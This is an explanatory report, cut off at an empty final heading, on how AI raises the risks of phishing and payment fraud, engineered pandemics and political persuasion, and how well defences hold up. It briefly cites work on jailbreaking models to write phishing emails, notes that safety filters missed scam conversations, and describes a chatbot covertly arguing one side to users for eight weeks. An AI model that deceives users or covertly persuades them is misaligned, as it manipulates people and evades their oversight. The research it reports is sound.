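A security key is a small device, or a feature built into a phone or laptop, that proves a user's identity to a website. It holds a separate secret for each site, and the browser checks the site's address before the key responds. A fake page has the wrong address, so it gets nothing useful, however convincing it looks. The user has no code to type in or read out.

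Google reported in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. In a 2019 study of its users' accounts, codes sent by text message stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks but only 76 percent of targeted ones. No user who relied solely on security keys fell victim to a targeted attack. Google helped develop the technology, and people who choose keys are probably more careful than average. But the way keys work explains the result, and their protection does not depend on how well an AI writes. Ho and colleagues also recommend keys, along with password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

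One-time codes are weaker because people can pass them on. UK Finance says criminals now talk victims into revealing the codes and use them to make purchases or set up digital wallets. The codes have still limited the damage. In frauds using stolen card details online, by phone or by post, the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. The number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed, going from £432 million to £424 million.

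An attacker can try to get around security keys by phoning the help desk, posing as an employee who has lost a key and asking for a new login. The help desk therefore needs to check identity without relying on the caller's voice.

### Checks on payments

A security key does nothing for someone who logs in to the real bank and sends money to a criminal. Here the results depend on whom the victim means to pay. In some scams the victim means to pay someone genuine and the criminal redirects the money. In others the victim believes in the criminal, who may be posing as a seller, a lover or an investment adviser. UK Finance's figures for seven of its eight scam types show the difference:

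| Type of scam | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Redirected payments** | | | |
| Fake police or bank staff | £90.9m | £137.3m | £55.5m |
| False invoices | £68.8m | £56.7m | £41.3m |
| Fake chief executives | £4.8m | £12.7m | £5.6m |
| **Payments to someone the victim believes in** | | | |
| Investments | £109.4m | £171.7m | £221.5m |
| Purchases | £51.1m | £64.1m | £118.1m |
| Advance fees | £22.2m | £32.1m | £58.4m |
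| Romance | £17.8m | £30.9m | £39.2m |

Banks can compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if they differ. This helps when a criminal has swapped the account details on a builder's invoice, but not when the victim means to pay the person who owns the account.

The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. UK Finance also credits advertising campaigns for the fall in police and bank impersonation, so teaching people one simple rule about what banks never ask may have worked better than teaching them to spot fake emails. Some criminals may also have switched to scams the checks do not catch. Total losses in 2025 were 37 percent higher than in 2020.

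Under a call-back rule, anyone who receives an unusual payment request must call the supposed sender on a number already on file. This guards against what happened at Fideuram, where the criminals made the confirming call themselves. The Arup employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a voice researcher's advice that families agree on a safe word, which scammers would not know even if they cloned a relative's voice perfectly.

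Nobody seems to have tested call-back rules or second approvals in a trial as large as the one in San Diego. Their value depends on the second check being independent. If a message fools 10 percent of employees and two of them judge it separately, both will approve it 1 percent of the time. The figure stays at 10 percent if the second person trusts the first, as when a finance department acts on its chairman's word.

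The effect of payment delays is also poorly measured, but there is reason to expect them to help. Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who recovered about €53 million. A delay before the money left would have allowed the same checks without having to recover it from abroad. Romance scams in the UK involve almost ten payments on average, so a bank that misses the first has several more chances to intervene. The closest thing to a measurement comes from bank branches, where staff learn to recognise customers in trouble and call the police. UK Finance says this stopped £58.8 million from being stolen in 2025, about a tenth of what victims lost through payments they authorised. But most payments don't involve a conversation with branch staff.

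### People who are harder to protect

Americans over 60 reported about $7.7 billion in losses in 2025, 37 percent more than in 2024, according to HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*. Older people may lose so much partly because they have more savings to steal. In a trial reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), AI-written emails compromised 11 percent of 108 older volunteers, but the trial had no younger group for comparison.

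An employer can require staff to use security keys, but a retired person is free to transfer money without calling a relative first. A small firm may have only one person who handles payments, so there is nobody to give a second approval. Romance-baiting gangs look for people who seem lonely and have money, and people who believe they are in a relationship may ignore every warning from their bank.

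### Reimbursement

UK banks must repay most victims of domestic transfer scams, up to £85,000. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88 percent of the money covered by the rules, in the 18 months to March 2026. Banks rejected only 3 percent of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care. The consumer group Which? points to a sharp rise in scams using international transfers and transfers within the same bank, which the rules do not cover.

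Reimbursement can save a victim from ruin, but it spreads the loss without preventing it. If a bank with a million customers repays a £10,000 theft, the cost comes to a penny per customer, and the criminal still has £10,000. Reimbursement may reduce fraud indirectly, since banks that have to pay for scams have more reason to stop them.

### Residual risk and verdict

Phishing for logins passes the test where organisations use security keys and protect the process for replacing them. Redirected payments probably pass too, if banks check payees' names and companies verify unusual requests through a separate channel. These measures work even when the victim is completely fooled, so better AI should not weaken them much. Fraud took about 5.7p of every £100 spent on UK cards in 2025, and people still use their cards, which suggests they will tolerate losses at that level.

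The worst cases still need attention, because the Fideuram fraud alone took more than the £60 million in losses to fake chief executives that UK Finance recorded between 2020 and 2025. Companies can limit such losses by applying the checks to everyone, including the chairman.

Defences are still inadequate against scams in which the victim trusts the criminal. UK losses from all four types of these scams reached record highs in 2025, and AI could replace most of the labour behind them. Longer payment delays and better detection by banks would help, but too many delays would disrupt ordinary payments, and a determined victim may wait until the payment goes through.

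Measures against the hazard therefore have to close the gap, but they don't have to restrict AI. Two-thirds of UK cases begin online, so platforms could verify sellers and remove fraudulent adverts before anyone sees them. Restricting what models will write looks less promising. The safety filters Gressel and colleagues tested caught none of the romance-baiting conversations, because friendly messages look harmless until someone asks for money.

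## Engineered pandemics

The hazard is the deliberate release of a pathogen (a virus or bacterium that causes disease) that spreads from person to person. Exposure is contact through shared air, the route by which the fastest pandemics spread. People are vulnerable if they lack immunity or are in poor health. Capacity consists of detection, vaccine production and hospitals. Stauffer and colleagues include deadly pandemics among ten hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. Most defences against a deliberate release would also work against a natural outbreak.

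### Whether AI helps people make pathogens

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and half had only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group.

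So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI was a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

AI makes a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not using their full capability.

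One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which a chatbot cannot easily teach. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, doubt that this will protect anyone for long. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the 2025 trial and attributed part of its weak result to mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Their finding is a good reason to expect more help from current models, but it does not measure how much more they would provide.

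There are other warning signs. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) notes that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses. Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026). Asking for help is far from having a working weapon, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to bioweapons") reports that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough.

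The main worry is that AI will increase the number of people who could carry out an attack. The biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that perhaps 30,000 people already had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. But nobody had yet identified a virus likely to start a new pandemic. If someone did, and one in a million of those people attempted a release each year (a made-up rate), there would be one attempt about every 33 years. If AI made ten times as many people capable, there would be one about every three years.

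### Why halving exposure does not halve the outbreak

Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability gives badly wrong answers for a contagious disease, and the simplest epidemic model shows why. Let R be the average number of people each case infects at the start, when nobody is immune, and let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Then:

z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

where e is about 2.718. The equation comes from working out who escapes. If a share z of the population catches the disease, and each of them has enough contact to infect R people chosen at random, then the average person has R × z such contacts over the whole outbreak. The chance of having none is e^(−R × z), so that is the share of people who escape. With R at 2.5, the two sides of the equation match when z is about 0.89, which means that 89 percent of people eventually catch the disease.

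A plain product would predict that halving the contacts halves the number of infections. The model gives a different answer depending on where R starts:

| R before | Share infected | R after halving | Share infected | Fall in infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 2.5 | 89% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 1.25 | 37% | 58% |
| 1.25 | 37% | 0.625 | No large outbreak | Nearly 100% |

An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would infect R people without defences, the defences have to block more than 1 − 1/R of transmission. That is 60 percent if R is 2.5, but about 93 percent if R is 15, which is typical of measles in a population without immunity.

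The model assumes a large population in which nobody is immune at first, everyone is equally susceptible and people mix at random. It also assumes that infection gives lasting immunity and that nobody changes their behaviour. Real people stay at home when their neighbours start dying, which usually makes outbreaks smaller. More realistic models give different percentages but still have a threshold. They can also track deaths, which may rise faster than infections once hospitals are full.

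Because of the threshold, a second defence can be worth more once the first is in place, whereas for the thousand organisations facing hackers it was worth less. Suppose cleaner air and respirators each cut transmission by 40 percent. Either one alone lowers R from 2.5 to 1.5, and 58 percent of people still catch the disease. Together they lower it to 0.9, which prevents a large outbreak.

### What is in use and what is only proposed

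Most of the defences exist in some form, but few are in place on the scale a pandemic would demand:

| Defence | In use | Proposed or on trial |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Models for hospitals and industry | Comfortable powered models for every essential worker |
| Ventilation and filtration | High rates in aircraft and some hospital rooms | Similar air cleaning in ordinary buildings |
| Ultraviolet light near the ceiling | Some hospitals and clinics | Whole hospitals, schools and care homes |
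| Far-UVC light | Small installations and trials | Most shared buildings |
| Wastewater monitoring | Tests for known viruses | Sequencing that would also find unknown ones |
| Vaccines | Designs within a day of sequencing | Vaccines ready within 100 days |

### Respirators

A powered respirator uses a battery-driven pump to blow filtered air into a mask. Esvelt estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a powered respirator in perfect condition would reduce this to between 1 and 6. The estimate is based on filter performance, not a trial, and the size of an infectious dose is very uncertain.

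Respirators also work only if people wear them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers promoted masks in half of 600 villages in Bangladesh. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 percent to 42 percent, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 percent. The villagers wore cloth or surgical masks, so the trial is better evidence about compliance than about respirators. A more lethal disease would probably persuade more people to cover their faces, but they would still have to take their masks off to eat and would find it hard to wear them at home all day.

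Esvelt's plan therefore concentrates on essential workers. By his count, the people who supply food, water, energy and policing make up 4.6 percent of the US population, and health care and critical manufacturing bring the total to just over 10 percent. He estimates that stockpiling and distributing enough protective equipment for one-seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. He wants respirators that are comfortable enough to wear for a whole shift, leave most of the face visible and still work if someone lifts the edge to adjust the fit. As of 2022, nobody had developed one that met his requirements.

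Protecting these workers would keep the water running and the shops stocked, which would prevent many deaths from causes other than the disease. It would not by itself bring R below 1, since most people would still have no respirator.

### Ventilation and filtration

Fresh or filtered air dilutes what an infected person breathes out. *Healthy indoor air is our fundamental need* describes calculations for a classroom and a barracks with a high ventilation rate of 14 litres per second per person. Even at that rate, a person with one of the most infectious pathogens could infect more than one other during a single event.

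Aircraft manage more than 20 changes of air an hour while their ventilation is running, and Esvelt reports that passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 there than in other indoor spaces. Matching that in an office is expensive and often noisy. Portable purifiers are cheaper, but they help in nursing homes only if people use them properly, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*

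*Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that installing ventilation, filtration and ultraviolet light on a mass scale would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68 percent. This would lower R, the average number of people each case infects, from 15 to 4.8, and about 99 percent of people would still catch the disease. The same cut would stop a pathogen with an R of 2.5 by lowering its R to 0.8.

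The American engineering society ASHRAE has approved a standard for infection control in buildings. *Film dosimetry for occupant exposure monitoring within Far‐UVC installations* argues that the standard's proposed levels of air cleaning are practical only with germicidal ultraviolet light.

### Ultraviolet light in schools and wards

Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes. Conventional germicidal lamps can also irritate skin and eyes, so installers mount them high on the wall and aim them at the air just below the ceiling. Warm air rises into the beam and then sinks back into the room.

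American schools tried these lamps against measles in the 1930s with some success, but later school trials gave mixed results. In one trial in New Haven, researchers fitted lamps in some classrooms in eight buildings and saw no effect on absences over four and a half months. Ryan (2023), in *Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students*, points out that trials tended to show better results when the lamps covered a whole building. This may be because children also catch infections in corridors and in classrooms without lamps.

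Ryan also analysed attendance records from a preschool that put lamps in every classroom in December 1945. Absences for respiratory illness fell by a third to a half, except in high summer. The records cover nine years, far longer than the earlier trials, but there was no comparison school. The records probably came from Westinghouse, which made the lamps.

Researchers ran a more direct test in a tuberculosis ward in Lima, Peru. For 535 days, they piped air from the ward to enclosures of guinea pigs, with the ward's ultraviolet lamps on some days and off on others. *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission* reports that 35 percent of the animals became infected when they breathed untreated air, compared with 9.5 percent when the lamps were on. This is good evidence that ultraviolet light can make the air of an occupied ward much less infectious.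 But the guinea pigs were exposed to the patients only through the ward's air, whereas people also meet in kitchens, buses and bedrooms.

The best recent trial suggests that this difference matters. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, installed ultraviolet air cleaners in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The two zones in each home took turns having the devices on for six weeks. Over 110 weeks there were 248 infections with the devices off and 227 with them on, a reduction in the infection rate of about 9 percent that could easily be chance. An analysis that the researchers added later found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 percent in infections per week. They had designed the trial to detect a 50 percent reduction, so it was too small to measure an effect of this size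 reliably. The devices also could not prevent infections that residents caught in their own rooms.

### Far-UVC light

Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light, usually 222 nanometres. It hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, so the lamps can shine on people and disinfect the air between them as they talk. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen et al., 2026) describes experiments in which far-UVC removed airborne bacteria as fast as 35 to 184 air changes an hour would.

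Kristensen and colleagues also tried the lamps in Danish care homes for six months. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms and one had them in common rooms and bedrooms:

| Lamps | Residents | Hospital-treated infections, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Common rooms | 76 | 88% lower |
| Common rooms and bedrooms | 89 | 31% lower (could be chance) |

Something other than the lamps probably accounts for much of the 88 percent reduction, because the home that also had lamps in the bedrooms did much worse. The researchers did not assign the lamps at random, the homes differed in how often staff cleaned them, and the totals included urinary infections, which cleaner air would hardly affect. One of the researchers also worked for the lamp's manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

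Better trials are under way. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes one with 848 conventional ultraviolet devices in 12 French nursing homes. Some contain a hidden filter that blocks the light, so neither staff nor residents can tell which ones work. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a randomised trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes. CHAIR (2026), a Canadian coalition against hospital infections, has announced pilots of ceiling-level ultraviolet light across whole hospitals.

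Safety and cost also limit how quickly far-UVC can be adopted. One international body recommends limiting daily exposure to 23 millijoules per square centimetre, while an American one allows 478 on the skin. Esvelt put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres at 2022 prices, and hoped efficient LEDs would lower it. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) sets out a plan by the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity to establish the right doses and check the biological and chemical effects before large trials.

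It is unclear whether these measures would prevent a large outbreak. *Are far UVC interventions overhyped*, a summary of research by the charity Founders Pledge, suggests that germicidal ultraviolet light can cut airborne spread by 30 to 75 percent. If that applied to all transmission, R would fall from 2.5 to between 1.75 and 0.63. With an R of 1.75, 71 percent of people would still catch the disease, while with an R of 0.63 there would be no large outbreak.

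### Detecting an outbreak

Many health authorities test sewage for viruses they already know about. Metagenomic monitoring sequences all the genetic material in a sample and looks for anything growing exponentially, so it can also detect a pathogen that nobody has seen before. Esvelt estimated that covering air travellers by sequencing samples from airports and aircraft would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or a couple of billion for a system that could detect every such threat. SecureBio's *Find out more* lists studies from 2024 and 2025 on where to sample and how to detect viruses in indoor air, so the method is still in development.

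If infections double every five days, a system that raises the alarm when 1 person in 10,000 has been infected gives about 17 more days of warning than one that does so at 1 in 1,000. But in a country of 100 million people, even the more sensitive system would not raise the alarm until 10,000 had been infected. As the villagers of Char Khali found with their shelter, warning and protection are useful only together, because respirators in a warehouse protect nobody until someone knows to hand them out.

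### Why vaccines may come too late

Scientists can design a genetic vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus, but testing, manufacture and distribution take far longer. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments have since set a target of 100 days.

Esvelt thinks even 100 days is too slow. Within 100 days of being sequenced in November 2021, the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that a virus released in many places at once would spread even faster. Omicron was unusually contagious, so it is a better guide to the worst cases than to a typical pandemic. But an attacker may choose a highly contagious pathogen, and may also design it to resist existing vaccines and drugs.

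Cleaner air could make a vaccine more useful by slowing an outbreak, even without stopping it. An outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every five days would reach about 100 million infections after 100 days. If cleaner air raised the doubling time to ten days, the total would be about 100,000, and most people could still benefit from a vaccine at that point.

### The case for defence, and its limits

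Esvelt argues for defence because filters and germicidal lamps work even when no one knows which pathogen is in the air. Lamps and ventilation also work while people go about their lives, which avoids much of the compliance problem. They could pay for themselves, since he cites an estimate that common infections cost the US economy about $300 billion in 2017, or roughly $2,000 per worker.

The follow-up, *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), distinguishes "wildfire" pandemics, which spread and kill quickly, from "stealth" pandemics, which infect many people before anyone notices. Defences fail in different ways against each. In a wildfire pandemic, people will want respirators, but the stockpile has to reach essential workers within days. In a stealth pandemic, nobody knows to wear one, so protection depends on monitoring and on air cleaning that is already running.

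A pathogen that spreads before symptoms appear is hard to contain even when people know it is circulating. Testing and isolation work only if people learn they are infectious before they infect others. Esvelt doubts that contact tracing can keep up with influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it.

Unprotected places are another serious limit. Suppose 40 percent of transmission happens at home and R is 2.5. Even if air cleaning stopped every infection outside the home, R would only fall to 1, the threshold for sustained spread. Suppose instead that lamps cut transmission by 80 percent in half of all shared buildings. R would fall to 1.9, and 77 percent of people would still catch the disease. Poorer countries would also have fewer lamps and respirators, and an outbreak established there would keep spreading abroad.

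Lamps do not fully solve the compliance problem either. Kristensen and colleagues found that people in the Danish care homes had unplugged a few. Most kinds of air cleaning also do little during close conversation, because the virus has only a short distance to travel. Esvelt expects that current far-UVC lamps would probably fail to contain a new pathogen as contagious as measles, even if they were installed everywhere.

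### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Esvelt wants "delay" measures on the hazard side to give the defences more time. One is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each customer and sequence before shipping. Members of an industry consortium already do this, but in 2022 Esvelt found it easy to identify companies outside it that presumably did not. He estimates that secure screening by every supplier would reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

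In the invented example, a hundredfold reduction would change one attempted release every 33 years to one every 3,300 years. Real attackers might find another supplier or another method, so the true benefit would be smaller. Screening against a list of known dangers is also less reliable for new sequences. Still, there is no evidence, or even a credible estimate, that any defence against airborne spread would achieve a hundredfold improvement across a whole population.

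Esvelt would also end public funding for research that tries to identify pandemic-capable viruses, and proposes a treaty banning the relevant experiments. These measures and screening do not restrict AI, but developers can also limit the biological help their models give. Guerra argues for several layers of defence because each has gaps.

The epidemic threshold strengthens the case for delay, because a half-finished programme of air cleaning may leave R well above 1. Most people who work in the protected buildings would then catch the disease somewhere else, whereas a half-finished programme to harden computer networks still protects the half that took part.

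### Residual risk and verdict

In the simple model, a pathogen with an R of 2.5 that kills 1 percent of the people it infects would cause about 73 million deaths worldwide if there were no defences. If hardening halved transmission, deaths would fall to about 30 million. That still exceeds the 6 to 20 million deaths that Stauffer and colleagues attribute to COVID-19, a toll few people would call tolerable. Judging by the care-home trials, today's devices also fall far short of halving transmission.

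Engineered pandemics therefore fail the test, at least for now. Hardening might be enough against a pathogen about as contagious as seasonal influenza, where cutting transmission by about a third could prevent a large outbreak. It falls far short against one that is as contagious as measles or spreads before people feel ill. For those, governments have to rely mainly on making a release less likely.

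The defences are still worth building because they would save lives in natural pandemics and ordinary winters, although it remains unclear who would pay to clean shared air. For now, the tolerable number of releases is close to zero. That could change if large trials showed that cleaning the air in most of the places where people meet cuts infections by well over half, and if essential workers had respirators they were willing to wear.

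## AI-generated political persuasion and false media

During the 2026 Texas Senate race, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, seemed to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that the committee used AI to make Talarico's likeness recite posts he had written years earlier, and labelled the video "AI-generated" on screen.

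The hazard is the production of misleading or manipulative material, such as a fake video or a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue for one side. Exposure is the audience it reaches. Vulnerability is people's readiness to believe it or act on it. Criminals use the same tools to impersonate people for money, but here the aim is to change opinions or votes.

Political material mostly reaches people who follow an account, pick a channel or ask a chatbot a question, so they choose much of their own exposure, whereas a flood reaches everyone on low ground. People who seek out politics tend to have firm opinions already. PolitiFact reports that the most widely spread AI-generated claims in the 2024 US election supported existing narratives. Multiplying audience size by the average person's persuadability will therefore overstate how many people change their minds.

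### Persuading people who take part

Participants in the largest experiments are paid to talk to a model, so these experiments measure vulnerability rather than exposure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

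Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The settings that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The same experiments suggest that restricting the strongest models would not remove the hazard. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

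*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Conversations with a model that favoured one candidate shifted participants' preferences more than video advertisements usually do. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result may not carry over to an actual campaign.

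By 2026, AI was beating experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared it with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions:

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
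| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects with real UK petitions too, so AI's influence extends beyond survey answers.

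### Reaching people at all

None of these experiments shows how often such conversations happen when nobody is paying for them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

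The researchers picked basic income because few people have fixed views on it and it connects to everyday talk about work and money. Even so, only a third of the first group had come across the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40 percent of the group still never came across it.

Their results make it possible to separate reach from persuasion, measured here in points on a five-point scale:

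| Treatment | Share who met the intended argument | Average shift among them | Average shift across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | Nearly all | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 51% | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of open persuasion. Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two, and weaker persuasion of the people it did reach accounts for the other factor of five. A passing remark persuades less than a long argument, and the hidden conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

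Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which found that 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. About one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. These shares can mislead, because someone who has hundreds of conversations a year may need only one to decide their vote. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* finds that people mostly want information, and want more of it near elections. Information also persuades best, so a slanted answer to a sincere question may be more dangerous than an unprompted remark.

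Campaigns can also pay for reach. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to them, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. At those rates, a million dollars would persuade about 13,500 to 20,800 people with chatbots, compared with 10,000 with ordinary campaigning. But ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because few voters will choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

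### False media in the 2026 midterms

Campaign advertising reaches people who did not ask for it, so this limit only partly applies. By 4 September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had counted at least 164 political ads made or altered with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them. According to Xinhua, the total had reached 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. All these figures are probably too low because subtle uses of AI are hard to spot.

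This large increase in the hazard had no obvious effect on the results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won. His victory is weak evidence that the ads failed, because Republicans lost heavily across the country and nobody knows what his margin would have been without the ads.

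Some false material reaches people through sources they already trust. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. Legitimate outlets published some of them. Their readers had not sought out propaganda, and their best protection would have been an editor who checked that the reporter existed.

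### Labels and provenance records

An AI label tells people that AI made the content. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about basic income and told half of them that ChatGPT had written it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change support for the policy. A researcher told Marketplace (2024) that labels on political ads had small effects, partly because many viewers missed them.

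Labels can also mislead. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on AI-made images became more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, perhaps because they took a missing label as a sign of truth. They also became less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. An AI label describes an image's origin, but viewers want to know whether the claim is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that labels warning of potential harm discourage sharing more than labels that only state an AI origin, but they require someone to judge which posts are harmful.

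Provenance records are a more technical form of labelling. A camera or AI program attaches a signed record to a file, showing where it came from and how software has changed it. Experts quoted in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) fear that voters will begin to doubt real footage, and a provenance record can prove that a genuine video is genuine. But a screenshot usually loses the record, and people making fakes can use software that never adds one. OpenAI acknowledges in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that provenance tools are not a complete solution. Voters cannot rely on chatbots instead, because in tests that Ahmed and colleagues ran at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, most chatbots could not recognise AI-made media, even when they had made it themselves.

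### Warnings, inoculation and media literacy

A short warning has produced the best result so far. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the shift in opinion by about 48 percent and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take had no measurable additional effect.

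The warning came just before the conversation, so the experiments cannot show whether it would still work after people had seen it many times. The researchers also leave open whether warnings make people resist good arguments as much as bad ones.

Inoculation teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating or false choices, before they encounter them. In 2022 a team led by the psychologist Jon Roozenbeek ran short videos of this kind as YouTube advertisements. Viewers questioned within a day had become about 5 percent better at recognising the techniques. This gain was small, and the test did not measure changes in belief or voting. In later experiments, the benefit faded as people forgot the lesson, although a reminder could restore some of it.

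Media-literacy teaching has a similar record. In a 2020 study led by Andrew Guess, a list of tips for spotting false news made Americans 26.5 percent better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones, and some of the gain lasted for weeks. The same tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India, so they may work least where schooling is poorest.

Emma Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in both false and true claims in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Even a small loss of belief in true claims can outweigh the benefit. Suppose someone sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones. A lesson that cuts belief in the false stories from 40 to 20 percent prevents one mistake, but it causes nearly five if it also cuts belief in the true stories from 80 to 75 percent.

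### Election offices

Election officials can concentrate on a narrower set of falsehoods, such as a wrong polling date or a fake report that a polling station has closed. PolitiFact reports that before the 2024 election, the federal Election Assistance Commission gave officials a toolkit for communicating about elections when fabricated information is circulating, and that states published pages to help voters identify such information.

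Preparation matters most in the last few days before an election, when a persuasive effect has no time to fade and a correction has little time to spread. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The state's attorney general publicly called it fake the next day. Nobody established how many people stayed at home, or how many would have done so without the correction. The case therefore shows that officials can respond quickly, but not how well a quick response works.

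### Who decides what people may see

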